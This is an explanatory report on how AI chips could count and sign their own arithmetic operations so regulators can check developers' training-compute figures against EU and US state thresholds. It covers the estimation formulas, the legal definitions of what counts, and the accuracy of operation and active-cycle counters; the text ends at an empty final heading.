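# Counting operations on AI chips to attest training compute

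## Training compute and what a signed chip count would add

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Regulators use it as a first filter because it roughly tracks how capable a model will be and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "systemic risk". A 2023 United States executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. In both cases, the developer supplies the operation count for its model. One proposal for checking that count is to have the AI chips count their own operations and sign the total, so that a regulator can compare the developer's figure with one that the developer could not easily have changed.

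### Operations and the hardware that performs them

An operation here is one addition or one multiplication. An operation on floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a row of digits plus an exponent that places the point, is called a FLOP. A count of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures speed as the number of these operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, the chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

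Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. To compute each number in the product of two matrices, the chip takes a row from the first and a column from the second, multiplies them pair by pair, and adds each result to a running total. One such step, a multiplication plus an addition, is called a multiply-accumulate and counts as two operations. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each takes 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 multiply-accumulates, or about 69 billion, which is about 137 billion operations. Counting each multiply-accumulate as one operation would halve the reported total.

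AI chips have special circuits for this work, called matrix units (Nvidia's name is tensor cores). The server version of Nvidia's H100 has 528 of them, according to NVIDIA (2022). They are far faster than the rest of the chip. Nvidia's H100 specification lists 67 trillion operations a second for the ordinary arithmetic units on 32-bit numbers and 989 trillion for the matrix units on 16-bit numbers.

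That comparison mixes two number formats. A format sets how many bits represent a number and how those bits are split between digits and exponent. FP32 uses 32 bits, BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter formats are less precise but faster to process. NVIDIA says FP8 needs half the storage of BF16 and runs at twice the rate. A chip therefore has several peak speeds, so a quoted peak depends on the format chosen. The H100 has two peaks for BF16 alone. Its specification lists 1,979 trillion operations a second, which assumes structured sparsity, a hardware mode that skips a fixed pattern of zeros. In dense arithmetic, which doesn't skip these zeros, the rate is the 989 trillion above.

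### Two estimates of the same total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for estimating training compute, but let developers use any method that in their best judgement comes within 30% of the correct figure.

One starts from the model. For a large dense transformer, the network design behind most language models, training compute C is approximately

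C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in training. "Dense" has a different sense here: every parameter takes part in processing every token.

The factor of 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token in a training step. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running total. This multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to correct the model. This takes two matrix products of the same size as the forward one, which add four operations. The first calculates how the error depends on each parameter, and the second carries the error back to the previous layer. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another,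 which grows with the length of the text but remains a small part of the total for a large model and texts of moderate length.

The Commission applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another of its examples, the developer had only 61 billion tokens of data but trained on them 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. A regulator who knew only the size of the dataset would underestimate the training compute by a factor of 164.

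The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilization, the average share of that peak that the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

Take 30,000 H100-class chips that train one model for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Their peak rate is 989 trillion dense BF16 operations a second. At full use they would perform

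30,000 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 2.56 × 10^26 operations.

No training run gets that much out of its chips, which spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Assume a utilization of 40%. The total is then 1.03 × 10^26. The 40% is an assumption for the sake of the example, and it refers to model FLOP utilization (MFU): the operations that the model's mathematics requires, divided by what the chips could have done at peak in the same time. (A related measure, hardware FLOP utilization, also includes work that the chips repeat.)

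The two methods should give the same total. A dense model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17.1 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.71 × 10^13 operations, which is again 1.03 × 10^26. A model half that size trained on twice as many tokens needs the same number.

### What the regulator takes on trust

Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. To calculate MFU, a developer normally needs to know how many operations the model required, and usually estimates this as 6 × P × D. When that MFU is put into the hardware formula, the number of chips, the time and the peak rate cancel, leaving 6 × P × D again. A regulator who receives both estimates therefore can't use one to check the other. If the developer understated the number of tokens, D, both will be too low by the same amount.

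An independent figure for utilization would remove the circularity, but utilization is the hardest input to get from outside. The peak rate is on a public specification sheet, once the regulator knows the chip and the number format. Purchase records or a cloud provider's bills provide some evidence of the number of chips and hours, but utilization depends on what happened inside the chips from second to second. In one of its examples, the Commission took 370,000 H100 chip-hours from the developer's published description of the model but assumed a utilization of 50%.

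In the running example, the assumed MFU determines whether the total exceeds 10^26. An MFU of 40% puts the total about 2.5% above 10^26, while 39% puts it just under. The Commission's 30% tolerance would span 0.72 × 10^26 to 1.33 × 10^26.

Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring training compute. They did not think the exact details were critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error changes when the largest runs cross a threshold by about ten weeks. That seems acceptable for a regulator who wants to know roughly when to start paying attention, but less so once a legal duty depends on the measurement and a developer has a reason to come in just below the threshold. Their argument also concerns honest imprecision, and a better formula will not stop a developer from leaving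 out half the run.

A signed count is meant to address that problem. It uses attestation, in which a device makes a statement about itself and signs it so that another party can check the signature. The device keeps a private key in its hardware, and the verifier (the regulator or auditor who checks the claim) receives the matching public key in advance. The device takes a measurement and computes a signature from the measurement and the private key. The verifier can then use the public key to confirm that this device signed exactly this number. If the operator (whoever runs the chips) changes a single digit afterwards, the check fails.

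A valid signature establishes where a number came from and that nobody has altered it since. If someone fed the signing circuit a false count, it will sign the false count. Still, suppose that every chip counts correctly. In the running example each would report about 3.4 × 10^21 operations, leaving aside any repeated work, and the regulator would add up 30,000 reports. This is what would become of each input:

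| Input | Running example | With a signed count from every chip |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 1 trillion and 17.1 trillion, or any pair with the same product | Not needed for the total |
| Running time | 100 days | Contained in the count |
| Utilization | 40% | Contained in the count |
| Peak rate | 989 trillion FLOP/s | Needed only if the chip counts working time and not operations |
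| Number of chips | 30,000 | Still the operator's claim |
| Purpose of the work | All of it went into one model | Still the operator's claim |

The developer also benefits, because the regulator can check a total without learning the number of parameters or tokens, which many companies treat as trade secrets.

The last two rows are the ones that rely on trust. An operator would no longer need to forge anything to get under 10^26, because leaving 750 of the 30,000 chips out of the report would be enough.

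### From better bookkeeping to signed counts

In 2020, before there were legal thresholds for training compute, a group of AI researchers looking for ways to make developers' claims checkable complained that the field had no common standard for reporting compute. Published figures were hard to compare because projects mixed number formats and kinds of chip, and reused earlier models. The researchers wanted one or more AI laboratories to account for a single project in great detail, as a pilot. They did not want to require comprehensive reports from everybody, because they doubted that a standard would work everywhere and knew that the accounting would cost money. They noted that if an organization had more computing power than its declared project used, an auditor with good figures could ask how the rest was used. The measurements would still depend on careful bookkeeping by the developer.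 The researchers discussed remote attestation as a separate tool, typically for showing which version of a program a machine was running.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes recording evidence of training on the chip itself, using snapshots of the model's weights rather than a count of operations. The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights, or parameters, held in the chip's memory. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of that copy, and stores it where the operator cannot change it. The developer keeps a training transcript: the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read out the hashes and test whether the transcript would have produced those weights. If the transcript passes, they can use it to determine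 the total training compute and much else, such as what kind of data was used.

Shavit's method needs few inspections to catch very large runs. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, a little larger than the running example, he calculates that inspectors would have to examine about 60 of an operator's 100,000 chips each year to have a 90% chance of catching it within a month of its end. This figure assumes that the chips work at their full rate and that there is a reliable test for faked transcripts, which he lists as an open problem. The guarantee also covers only runs at least twice as large as the threshold that inspectors set, although they can always lower it. The method is good at finding a large undeclared run, but a count seems better suited to checking whether a declared run came to 0.99 or 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, even though a count cannot show which model the chips were training.

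*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report that grew out of a workshop in August 2024, proposes that chips carry meters for clock cycles or other signs of computational activity, and that each chip sign its readings with its own private key. The readings are meant for checking reports made under legal rules such as the AI Act. The paper calls these signed measurements compute accounting, a term also used more broadly for comparing the compute that chips used with the compute that declared work accounts for. It treats the choice of which quantity to meter as an open research question.

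Much of the technology needed for a signed count already exists in some form. O'Gara and colleagues point out that AI chips have performance counters, which engineers use to find faults and speed up programs, and which can count floating-point operations. However, the user can reset them. The technology for signing also exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposals for regulating chips through their hardware, describes the H100 as having keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware, and remote attestation. The missing part is a counter that the operator cannot reset, with its count signed so that a regulator can check it. Some designs would put this mechanism in the AI chip, and others in a separate trusted processor beside it, known as a guarantee processor.

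As of October 2026, no deployed system appears to attest training compute to a regulator by counting operations on chips. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues described their version as something chips "could be designed" to do, and the April 2026 survey still lists FLOP tracking as a function of a proposed architecture. A chipmaker or a government may have built a prototype without announcing it.

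## Decide which operations the law's total includes

A chip could count every operation correctly and still give a regulator the wrong number, because legal definitions of training compute leave out some of the work that chips do for a model and include some work that doesn't look like training. The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) use total training compute, as they define it, to decide which models or companies their rules on advanced AI cover. The EU's guidelines have a detailed annex on what belongs in the total, while the state definitions are two sentences long.

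The states' threshold is also ten times the EU's. The 30,000 chips in the running example perform about 1.03 × 10^24 operations a day, so they pass the EU's 10^25 on the tenth day of training and the states' 10^26 on the 98th. A dispute over a few days' operations could decide whether state law applies, though it wouldn't change the model's status in Europe.

### What counts in Europe

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under recital 111, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, this includes computation for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. The recital's examples are pre-training (the first, very large run on general data), fine-tuning (further training on smaller, selected data) and generating synthetic data (training material that a model writes).

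The European Commission turned this into a general rule in its 2025 guidelines. Developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly contributed to updating its parameters. Reinforcement learning therefore counts, although the annex does not name it, because it scores the model's answers and updates the parameters to raise those scores. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

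If the public cannot access a synthetic dataset, the developer counts every forward pass used to generate it, including those for discarded samples. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100. If the data is publicly accessible, the developer may leave out these forward passes, because it may be impossible to tell the data from other public data. Read literally, this rule would let a developer lower its total by publishing the data, without doing any less computation.

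The Commission also lists work that "need not" count:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- exploratory research that helps the model only through what people learned from it, and failed experiments in generating data
- training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
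- recomputation, the repeating of part of the forward pass to save memory

"Need not" is a permission. One developer can include its recomputation and another can omit it, and both will have followed the guidelines.

The total can include one part of an activity and exclude another. In distillation, it excludes training the parent model but includes the forward passes that produced the parent's outputs if those outputs are private synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, it excludes training the reward model. The annex has no specific rule for running the reward model to score answers, but this probably counts under the general rule because the scores affect the parameter updates.

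The total also depends on the period it covers. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run and including any later changes by the same developer, even after release. A model can therefore cross the threshold months after people start using it. Small experiments before the large run don't count. If the developer builds a model by averaging the parameters of earlier models, the compute used to train those models also counts, so chips may have done some of the relevant operations long before the project began.

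A different test applies when another company modifies the model. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the running example, the threshold is about 3.4 × 10^25 operations.

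### What counts in the American states

California was first, enacting the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The revoked Executive Order 14110 had used the same threshold.

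New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer by its spending on compute, with limits of $5 million for a single frontier model and $100 million overall, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that replaced the spending test with a revenue test and aligned the definition of a frontier model with California's. The law firm Davis Polk calls the two states' thresholds identical. Illinois used the same definition in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026.

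These definitions leave a lot open. The amended New York law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), doesn't define "operation". If a multiply-accumulate were one operation, the running example would come to 0.51 × 10^26, far below the threshold. The word "integer" could instead inflate the total, because chips constantly do integer arithmetic to compute memory addresses and keep track of loops. Legislators presumably didn't mean to include that arithmetic, but nothing in the text excludes it.

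The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (Article 3(67)). An assignment stores a value, so a literal reader would have to count every copy of a number from one place to another. The Commission's two estimation formulas count only arithmetic, which seems to settle the question in practice. However, the definition leaves out integer arithmetic. On a literal reading, a model trained in an 8-bit integer format would have almost no training compute in Europe but its full amount in California.

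The state laws don't specify whether generating synthetic data counts, and the answer could determine whether they apply to a model. Suppose that, of the 100 days in the running example, the chips spent six generating private training data and the other 94 training on it, at the same rate throughout. All 100 days count in the EU, for a total of 1.03 × 10^26. If "the original training run" covers only the 94 days, the state total is 0.96 × 10^26 and the model isn't a frontier model. A regulator could reply that the New York total "shall include" the training run and later modifications but can include other operations too. Both readings seem reasonable.

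It is similarly unclear whether the duties apply to a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. New York's total for the model includes the original training run, but the law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. This suggests that the company's own operations determine whether it has the duties. The definition also makes the law depend on intention, which a counter cannot record.

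The EU and all three states count training done after pre-training as well as pre-training itself. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, which would avoid many of these questions and be easier to build into a chip. They argued that scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, describe only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to measure compute again every time a company fine-tuned a model, since many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. But they cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so a total limited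 to pre-training would miss more today than it did in 2024.

| | EU: AI Act and 2025 guidelines | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Integer operations | No rule | Included |
| Fine-tuning | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | Included under the general rule; training of reward models may be left out | Included |
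| Synthetic data generation | Included if the data is not public, with rejected samples | Silent |
| Failed or discarded runs | Exploratory research and failed data experiments may be left out; silent on abandoned parts of the main run | Silent |
| Recomputation | May be left out | Silent |
| Number format | All floating-point formats count equally | Silent, apart from naming integers and floating-point numbers |
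| Sparsity | Silent, though an H100 example uses the dense peak rate | Silent |
| Estimation methods | Any that meets the margin; the annex describes one from hardware use and one from the model's architecture | None prescribed |
| Error margin | 30% of the reported estimate | None |

The rows on recomputation imply that a chip counting every operation it executes will come closer to the total under a literal reading of the state laws than to the European total, even though the European rules are more detailed.

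### How accurate the count has to be

The 30% margin in the EU annex is a share of the reported estimate, not of the true total. If a developer reports E, the true total should lie between 0.7E and 1.3E. So for a true total T, the reported figure can range from T/1.3 to T/0.7, or from 77% to 143% of T. A developer could therefore report 1.0 × 10^25 operations for a model that took 1.3 × 10^25, and the reported figure would not be above the threshold.

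The European Commission allows this much because developers may have to estimate before training is complete. They should estimate the total before the large run starts and, if it exceeds 10^25, notify the Commission within two weeks. Those who expect to stay below should monitor their actual use. A counter could do this monitoring, though it can't help with the forecast. It would also limit how developers can use the margin, which depends on their "best judgement", because a company that holds a signed count of 1.3 × 10^25 can hardly judge in good faith that the total is 1.0 × 10^25.

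A regulator who wants to show that a report is outside the margin also has to allow for errors in the counter. Suppose the count may be off by a fraction c of the true total in either direction. A count of M then proves only that the true total is at least M / (1 + c). The report is demonstrably too low when

M > 1.3 × (1 + c) × E.

The count has to exceed the report by about 37% if the counter is accurate to 5%, and by 69% if it is accurate to only 30%. A developer could hide a great deal of training in a 69% gap.

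An accuracy of about 5% would probably be enough for Europe, because developers report the total to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and that rounding alone can shift it by up to 5%. The states allow no margin, so on paper a single operation above 10^26 is enough to cross the threshold. The running example is 2.5% above that threshold, which a counter accurate to 1% could establish but one accurate to 5% could not. Even a perfect counter would not settle the dispute over the six days of synthetic data, which make up 6% of the total.

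### Who checks the figure today

In the EU, the developer sends the Commission its estimate and an explanation of its method, and is expected to document its assumptions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and evaluate models itself. These powers would let it ask for the records behind a figure, but the guidelines do not provide for a routine audit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* looked at the EU, the UK and the revoked US order, and found no independent technical way in any of them to confirm a reported total or detect an undisclosed run.

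New York and California don't routinely receive a training compute figure to check. Under the New York State Senate's text, a large developer files a disclosure statement with its name, addresses, owners and contacts, and publishes a transparency report for each new frontier model. The text doesn't list training compute among the contents of either document. AGORA's *California SB 53*, an entry in a database of AI laws, summarizes developers' duties in California as safety frameworks, risk assessments and transparency reports, and mentions no compute report. In both states, the company itself decides whether its model has crossed 10^26. New York's new oversight office can consider further reporting requirements, so it could perhaps ask for a compute figure, or a signed count, without new legislation.

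Illinois is the first state to require an annual audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley contrasts it with the earlier laws, under which developers reported their own compliance.

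The audit was not designed to check training compute, though. In the engrossed bill, a version that preceded the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to examine compliance with Section 10, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and similar duties, while the 10^26 definition is in Section 5. An auditor might still see the compute figures, because checking that a developer published a report for every new frontier model requires knowing which models are frontier models, and the bill grants access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. But this works only for developers that already accept that the law covers them, since a company that counts only 0.99 × 10^26 operations for each of its models never has to hire an auditor.

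### A specification for the chip designer

No single number satisfies both the European and the state rules. The chip should therefore keep several subtotals, from which a regulator can calculate either total. The legal texts support the following list of events to include:

- every multiplication and every addition in matrix products, so that a multiply-accumulate counts as two
- floating-point arithmetic outside the matrix unit, which all the definitions cover even though the formula based on parameters and tokens omits it
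- floating-point operations in every format at equal weight, whatever the number of bits
- integer multiplications and additions on the model's own data, in a separate subtotal that the states add and the EU, for now, does not
- operations in sparse mode, also in a separate subtotal, because no text settles whether skipped zeros count
- forward passes without a backward pass, since private synthetic data and reinforcement learning depend on them

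The count should exclude integer arithmetic for addresses and loops, copying and storing numbers, and time when the chip does no arithmetic. The first two exclusions rest on a sensible reading of the laws rather than their wording, so a regulator should confirm them in writing before anyone builds them into a chip.

That leaves the judgements that no chip can make, because the same operations count or don't count depending on what they were for:

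- Did a forward pass produce training data, test the model or answer a customer?
- Is the synthetic data publicly accessible, and will it still be next year?
- Was a run an experiment, or part of the training of the model that the developer released?
- Did a repeated calculation save memory, or was it new work that happened to look the same?
- Which earlier models contributed parameters, and on whose chips did they train?
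- Is a later modification "material"?

The operator has to answer these questions in a declaration that accompanies the count. In the running example, the chips would sign the same count of 1.03 × 10^26 operations whether they spent the six days generating training data or answering customers.

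## Choose what the chip counts

A chip could count the operations it executes, the clock cycles in which its matrix units are working, or just the time it spends running programs or switched on. The laws are about operations, so a count of operations needs the least interpretation. A count of active cycles is nearly as good if the verifier knows how many operations the chip can do per cycle. Running time gives little more than an upper limit on operations. The best design is probably to count operations, with active cycles as a check. A chip of known design can only do so many operations per cycle, so a mismatch between the two counts would reveal a fault.

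Each option needs a counter, a register on the chip whose value increases when a chosen event occurs. AI chips already have performance counters, which show what a chip can count and how accurately. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress these counters, so they are not evidence in their present form.

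### Operations executed

A matrix unit executes instructions that each multiply two small blocks of numbers and add the result to a third. The chip's design fixes the size of the blocks, so a given type of instruction always performs the same number of operations. For 16-bit numbers on the A100's generation of chips, the size is 16 × 8 × 16, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* by the Nvidia engineers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026). One instruction multiplies a 16 × 16 block by a 16 × 8 block, which takes 2 × 16 × 8 × 16 = 4,096 operations. A counter can therefore add 4,096 every time the chip executes this instruction.

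Multiplying a matrix with m rows and k columns by one with k rows and n columns takes m × k × n multiply-accumulates, or 2mkn operations. If m, k and n are all 4,096, as in the earlier example, that is about 137 billion operations. The chip divides the m rows into 256 blocks of 16, the n columns into 512 blocks of 8, and the k steps into 256 blocks of 16, so it runs 256 × 512 × 256, or about 33.6 million, instructions. Each instruction performs 4,096 operations, so the count comes to the same 137 billion.

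AMD's Instinct chips have counters of this kind. AMD's *MI300 and MI200 Series performance counters and metrics* lists one for each of five number formats, and each counts matrix operations "in the unit of 512". The multiplication above should raise the reading by about 268 million if a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, or 134 million if it counts as one. AMD gives the unit as FLOP, which suggests two, but the wording leaves some doubt, so a regulator should check by running one multiplication of known size.

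Verifiers have other reasons not to rely on these counters yet. AMD says its validation of all of them is still preliminary, and AMD's *System Speed-of-Light* warns that some Instinct models lack FLOP counters altogether. The five listed formats also don't include FP8, although AMD (2024) gives an FP8 matrix rate for the MI300A. A verifier would have to find out where FP8 work shows up before trusting a total.

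Nvidia's nearest equivalent is in Nsight Compute, a tool developers use to examine individual programs. A reply in *Tensor Core Flops*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, lists 20 such metrics for one graphics chip. They count the operations executed in the matrix units by number format, with separate figures for integers and for sparse and dense mode. These are close to the subtotals a regulator would need to apply both the European and the state rules. However, Pedersen and colleagues describe tools like Nsight Compute as unsuitable for continuous monitoring, because someone has to set them up for each job and they slow the program down.

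#### Padding

A count of executed operations is usually higher than 2mkn. The software divides the result matrix into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one part of the chip. If the matrix doesn't divide evenly, the software pads the last tiles with zeros and the chip computes them in full.

Suppose the tiles are 128 rows high and the first matrix has 4,100 rows instead of 4,096. It needs 33 tiles, which cover 4,224 rows. The multiplication requires 138 billion operations, but the chip executes 142 billion, or 3.0% more. Some programs also group tiles in pairs, which would round the 33 tiles up to 34 and raise the excess to 6.1%. Padding adds the largest proportion of extra work when matrices are very small. A matrix with a single row would fill a whole 128-row tile, and the chip would execute 128 times the necessary operations, although the software normally chooses smaller tiles in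 such cases.

Pedersen and colleagues measured the excess on the H100 and the newer GB200. For square matrices with at least 4,096 rows and a size divisible by 128, padding added 2–3% on average and about 9% at most. For large matrices of arbitrary size, the average was around 5% and the maximum about 12%. Below 512 rows, the excess could exceed 50%, but training large models rarely involves matrices that small.

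It isn't obvious whether a regulator should subtract padding from the count. The chip did execute those operations, but the European Commission's formula, based on parameters and tokens, leaves them out. In the running example, padding of 2.5% would raise the count from 1.03 × 10^26 to 1.05 × 10^26, which wouldn't change the model's legal status. But the same padding would push a model that needed only 0.98 × 10^26 operations just above 10^26, and its developer would have good reason to object.

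For one family of Nvidia's multiplication programs, Pedersen and colleagues could predict the number of executed operations to within 1,000 from the matrix dimensions and the tile sizes in the program's name. For two other families, part of the tile layout isn't visible in advance, so a verifier may not be able to calculate the padding exactly. But padding can only raise the count, so a developer can't use it to hide training.

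#### Arithmetic outside the matrix units

Counters on the matrix units miss the arithmetic that the chip's ordinary units do. AMD has separate counters for additions, multiplications and fused multiply-adds on the ordinary units in each number format, but they count instructions rather than operations. Each instruction applies to a group of up to 64 parallel threads, some of which may be inactive, so the verifier also needs to know how many were active. A fused multiply-add counts as two operations, and Nsight Compute applies the same factor of two, according to *About the flops in ncu report*, another forum thread. AMD's overall instruction count for the ordinary units would be a poor substitute because it also includes integer operations and address calculations, according to AMD's *Pipeline metrics*.

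Counting only matrix multiplications probably misses few operations. Pedersen and colleagues cite a measurement that matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the operations in one standard type of transformer layer. Monfared and colleagues claim only "over 90%" for large language models. If the true share were near 90%, the count would be about 10% too low. That is well within the European Commission's 30% margin, but the state laws allow no margin, and an error of that size would put the running example below 10^26. Counting both matrix multiplications and other arithmetic is safer.

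#### What the counter would cost

Counting takes only a register and a circuit that adds a fixed number for each instruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs for metering on the chip and ranks the reuse of existing performance counters as the cheapest, but also the weakest against an operator who wants to cheat. A more secure design, by the researcher James Petrie, would spread 10,000 small security blocks over the chip, each of which reduces a usage allowance as the chip works. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would need up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Most of those transistors are for security, such as the circuits that check licences.

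### Active cycles of the matrix units

The second option is to count the clock cycles in which a matrix unit is working. AMD has a counter that does this for its matrix units. Nvidia offers a related figure, "tensor activity", through its Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which operators use to monitor large numbers of chips. Nvidia's *Profiling* defines tensor activity as the fraction of cycles in which the matrix units were active.

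To turn this fraction into a share of the chip's peak speed, Pedersen and colleagues multiply it by the clock speed:

share of peak = A × f / f_max

A is the fraction of active cycles, f is the actual clock speed and f_max is the highest clock speed of the matrix units. The last term is necessary because chips slow their clocks to limit heat and power use. In one sustained multiplication on an H100, the clock averaged 1,352 MHz, while its matrix units can run at 1,830 MHz. Ignoring the difference would overstate the work by 35%.

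In an example from Nvidia's documentation, a test program on an A100 performs about 253 trillion operations a second while DCGM reports a tensor activity of 0.93. Multiplying 0.93 by the A100's peak of 312 trillion gives 290 trillion, which is 15% too high. A reduced clock speed would explain the discrepancy, but the example does not show the clock speed.

Someone could even get the maximum clock speed wrong. Most of the H100 runs at up to 1,980 MHz, and using that figure instead of 1,830 MHz would cause an 8% error.

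A chip that reported the number of active cycles, rather than a fraction, would avoid these corrections. An H100 has 132 multiprocessors, which are groups of computing units, and the matrix units in each can perform 4,096 BF16 operations per cycle at any clock speed. In the running example, each multiprocessor would report about 6.3 × 10^15 active cycles. Multiplying that by 132 and by 4,096 gives the chip's 3.4 × 10^21 operations.

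The number 4,096 is the weak point because it depends on the number format and the chip model. AMD's 2024 figures show the 16-bit matrix rate per compute unit doubling from 1,024 to 2,048 operations per cycle between two generations. The verifier therefore needs a table of these rates and a record of which formats the chip used. A chip may also have more than one matrix circuit. A user on Nvidia's developer forum quotes Nsight Compute descriptions of two separate matrix pipelines, each with its own active-cycle figure, so a counter on one would miss work in the other.

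#### How accurate active cycles are

Pedersen and colleagues tested the method on 500 random matrix multiplications for each of seven combinations of chip and number format. Each ran for five minutes, and they compared the share of peak calculated from active cycles with the speed the program actually achieved. On the H100, the average error was 1.9 percentage points for FP16 and 1.6 for FP8. Nearly all of this error came from padding, and correcting for it reduced the error to below 0.1 points in both formats. On the GB200, the average error was between 0.6 and 2.1 points before the correction and between 0.7 and 1.2 after it.

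These errors are in percentage points of the chip's peak, so their effect on the total depends on utilization. At 40% utilization, an error of two points is 5% of the total. The total in the running example could then come out between 0.97 × 10^26 and 1.08 × 10^26.

The same researchers also studied real training, which is less uniform than a loop of multiplications. They compared active cycles with the utilization that training software reported for 608 jobs on H100s over two weeks in 2025. The averages across all jobs were 25.0% and 25.1%, but the two figures for each job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. Some of the largest gaps came from mistakes in the software's figures. For jobs on 768 chips or more, the average gap was below five points at every job size. That can still be a large share of the work. It was 12% for jobs on 1,024 chips, where the gap averaged 4.1 points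 and utilization averaged 35%.

The two measures agreed most closely during a month of training on 6,144 GB200s, when they were within one point of each other on average. Active cycles therefore seem accurate enough to detect that a developer has left out a quarter of its training compute. They probably aren't accurate enough to settle whether the running example exceeds the state threshold, because it does so by only 2.5%.

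### Time in use and time switched on

The "GPU utilization" percentage that many monitoring tools display does not measure how much computation a chip performs, which is what a regulator needs to know. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, a reference page for people who run computing clusters, defines it as the percentage of time during which one or more kernels (programs that run on the chip) were executing. A kernel that occupied a single multiprocessor of an H100 and kept adding the same two numbers would produce a reading of 100%, even though the matrix units did nothing.

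DCGM has a finer measure, the share of time that each multiprocessor had at least one group of threads active, averaged over all multiprocessors. A kernel running on only one of 132 multiprocessors would score less than 1%. But NVIDIA counts threads as active even when they are only waiting for data from memory. It says a score of at least 80% is necessary, but not sufficient, for effective use of the chip.

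Memory activity, another DCGM field, is the fraction of cycles in which the chip sends data to or receives data from its memory. It can't be used to measure arithmetic either. In Nvidia's A100 test, a program that hardly used the memory performed 253 trillion operations a second with a memory activity of 0.000. A program that only copied data would have high memory activity but do little or no arithmetic.

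To convert any of these times into operations, the verifier has to multiply by the peak rate and by an assumed utilization, which brings back the number that the developer could choose to its advantage. In Pedersen and colleagues' data, reported utilization averaged 35.0% for jobs on 1,024 chips but only 12.4% for jobs on 1,536 chips, so a value that was right for one group would be wrong by nearly a factor of three for the other. A team training a robot model on 256 H100s found that a debugging option had been left on, and removing it raised the use of the matrix units 2.5-fold. The chips were on and training the same model before and after, so a record of running time would have shown no change.

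The one good use of running time is to prove that an operator could not have reached a threshold. At the H100's peak dense BF16 rate, about 11,700 chips would be needed to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. An operator with 5,000 chips could therefore show that its BF16 training over that period stayed below the threshold, without counting operations. This is also the simplest option, since the chip only has to count clock cycles, which O'Gara and colleagues list among the quantities a signed meter could record.

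### Running totals and samples

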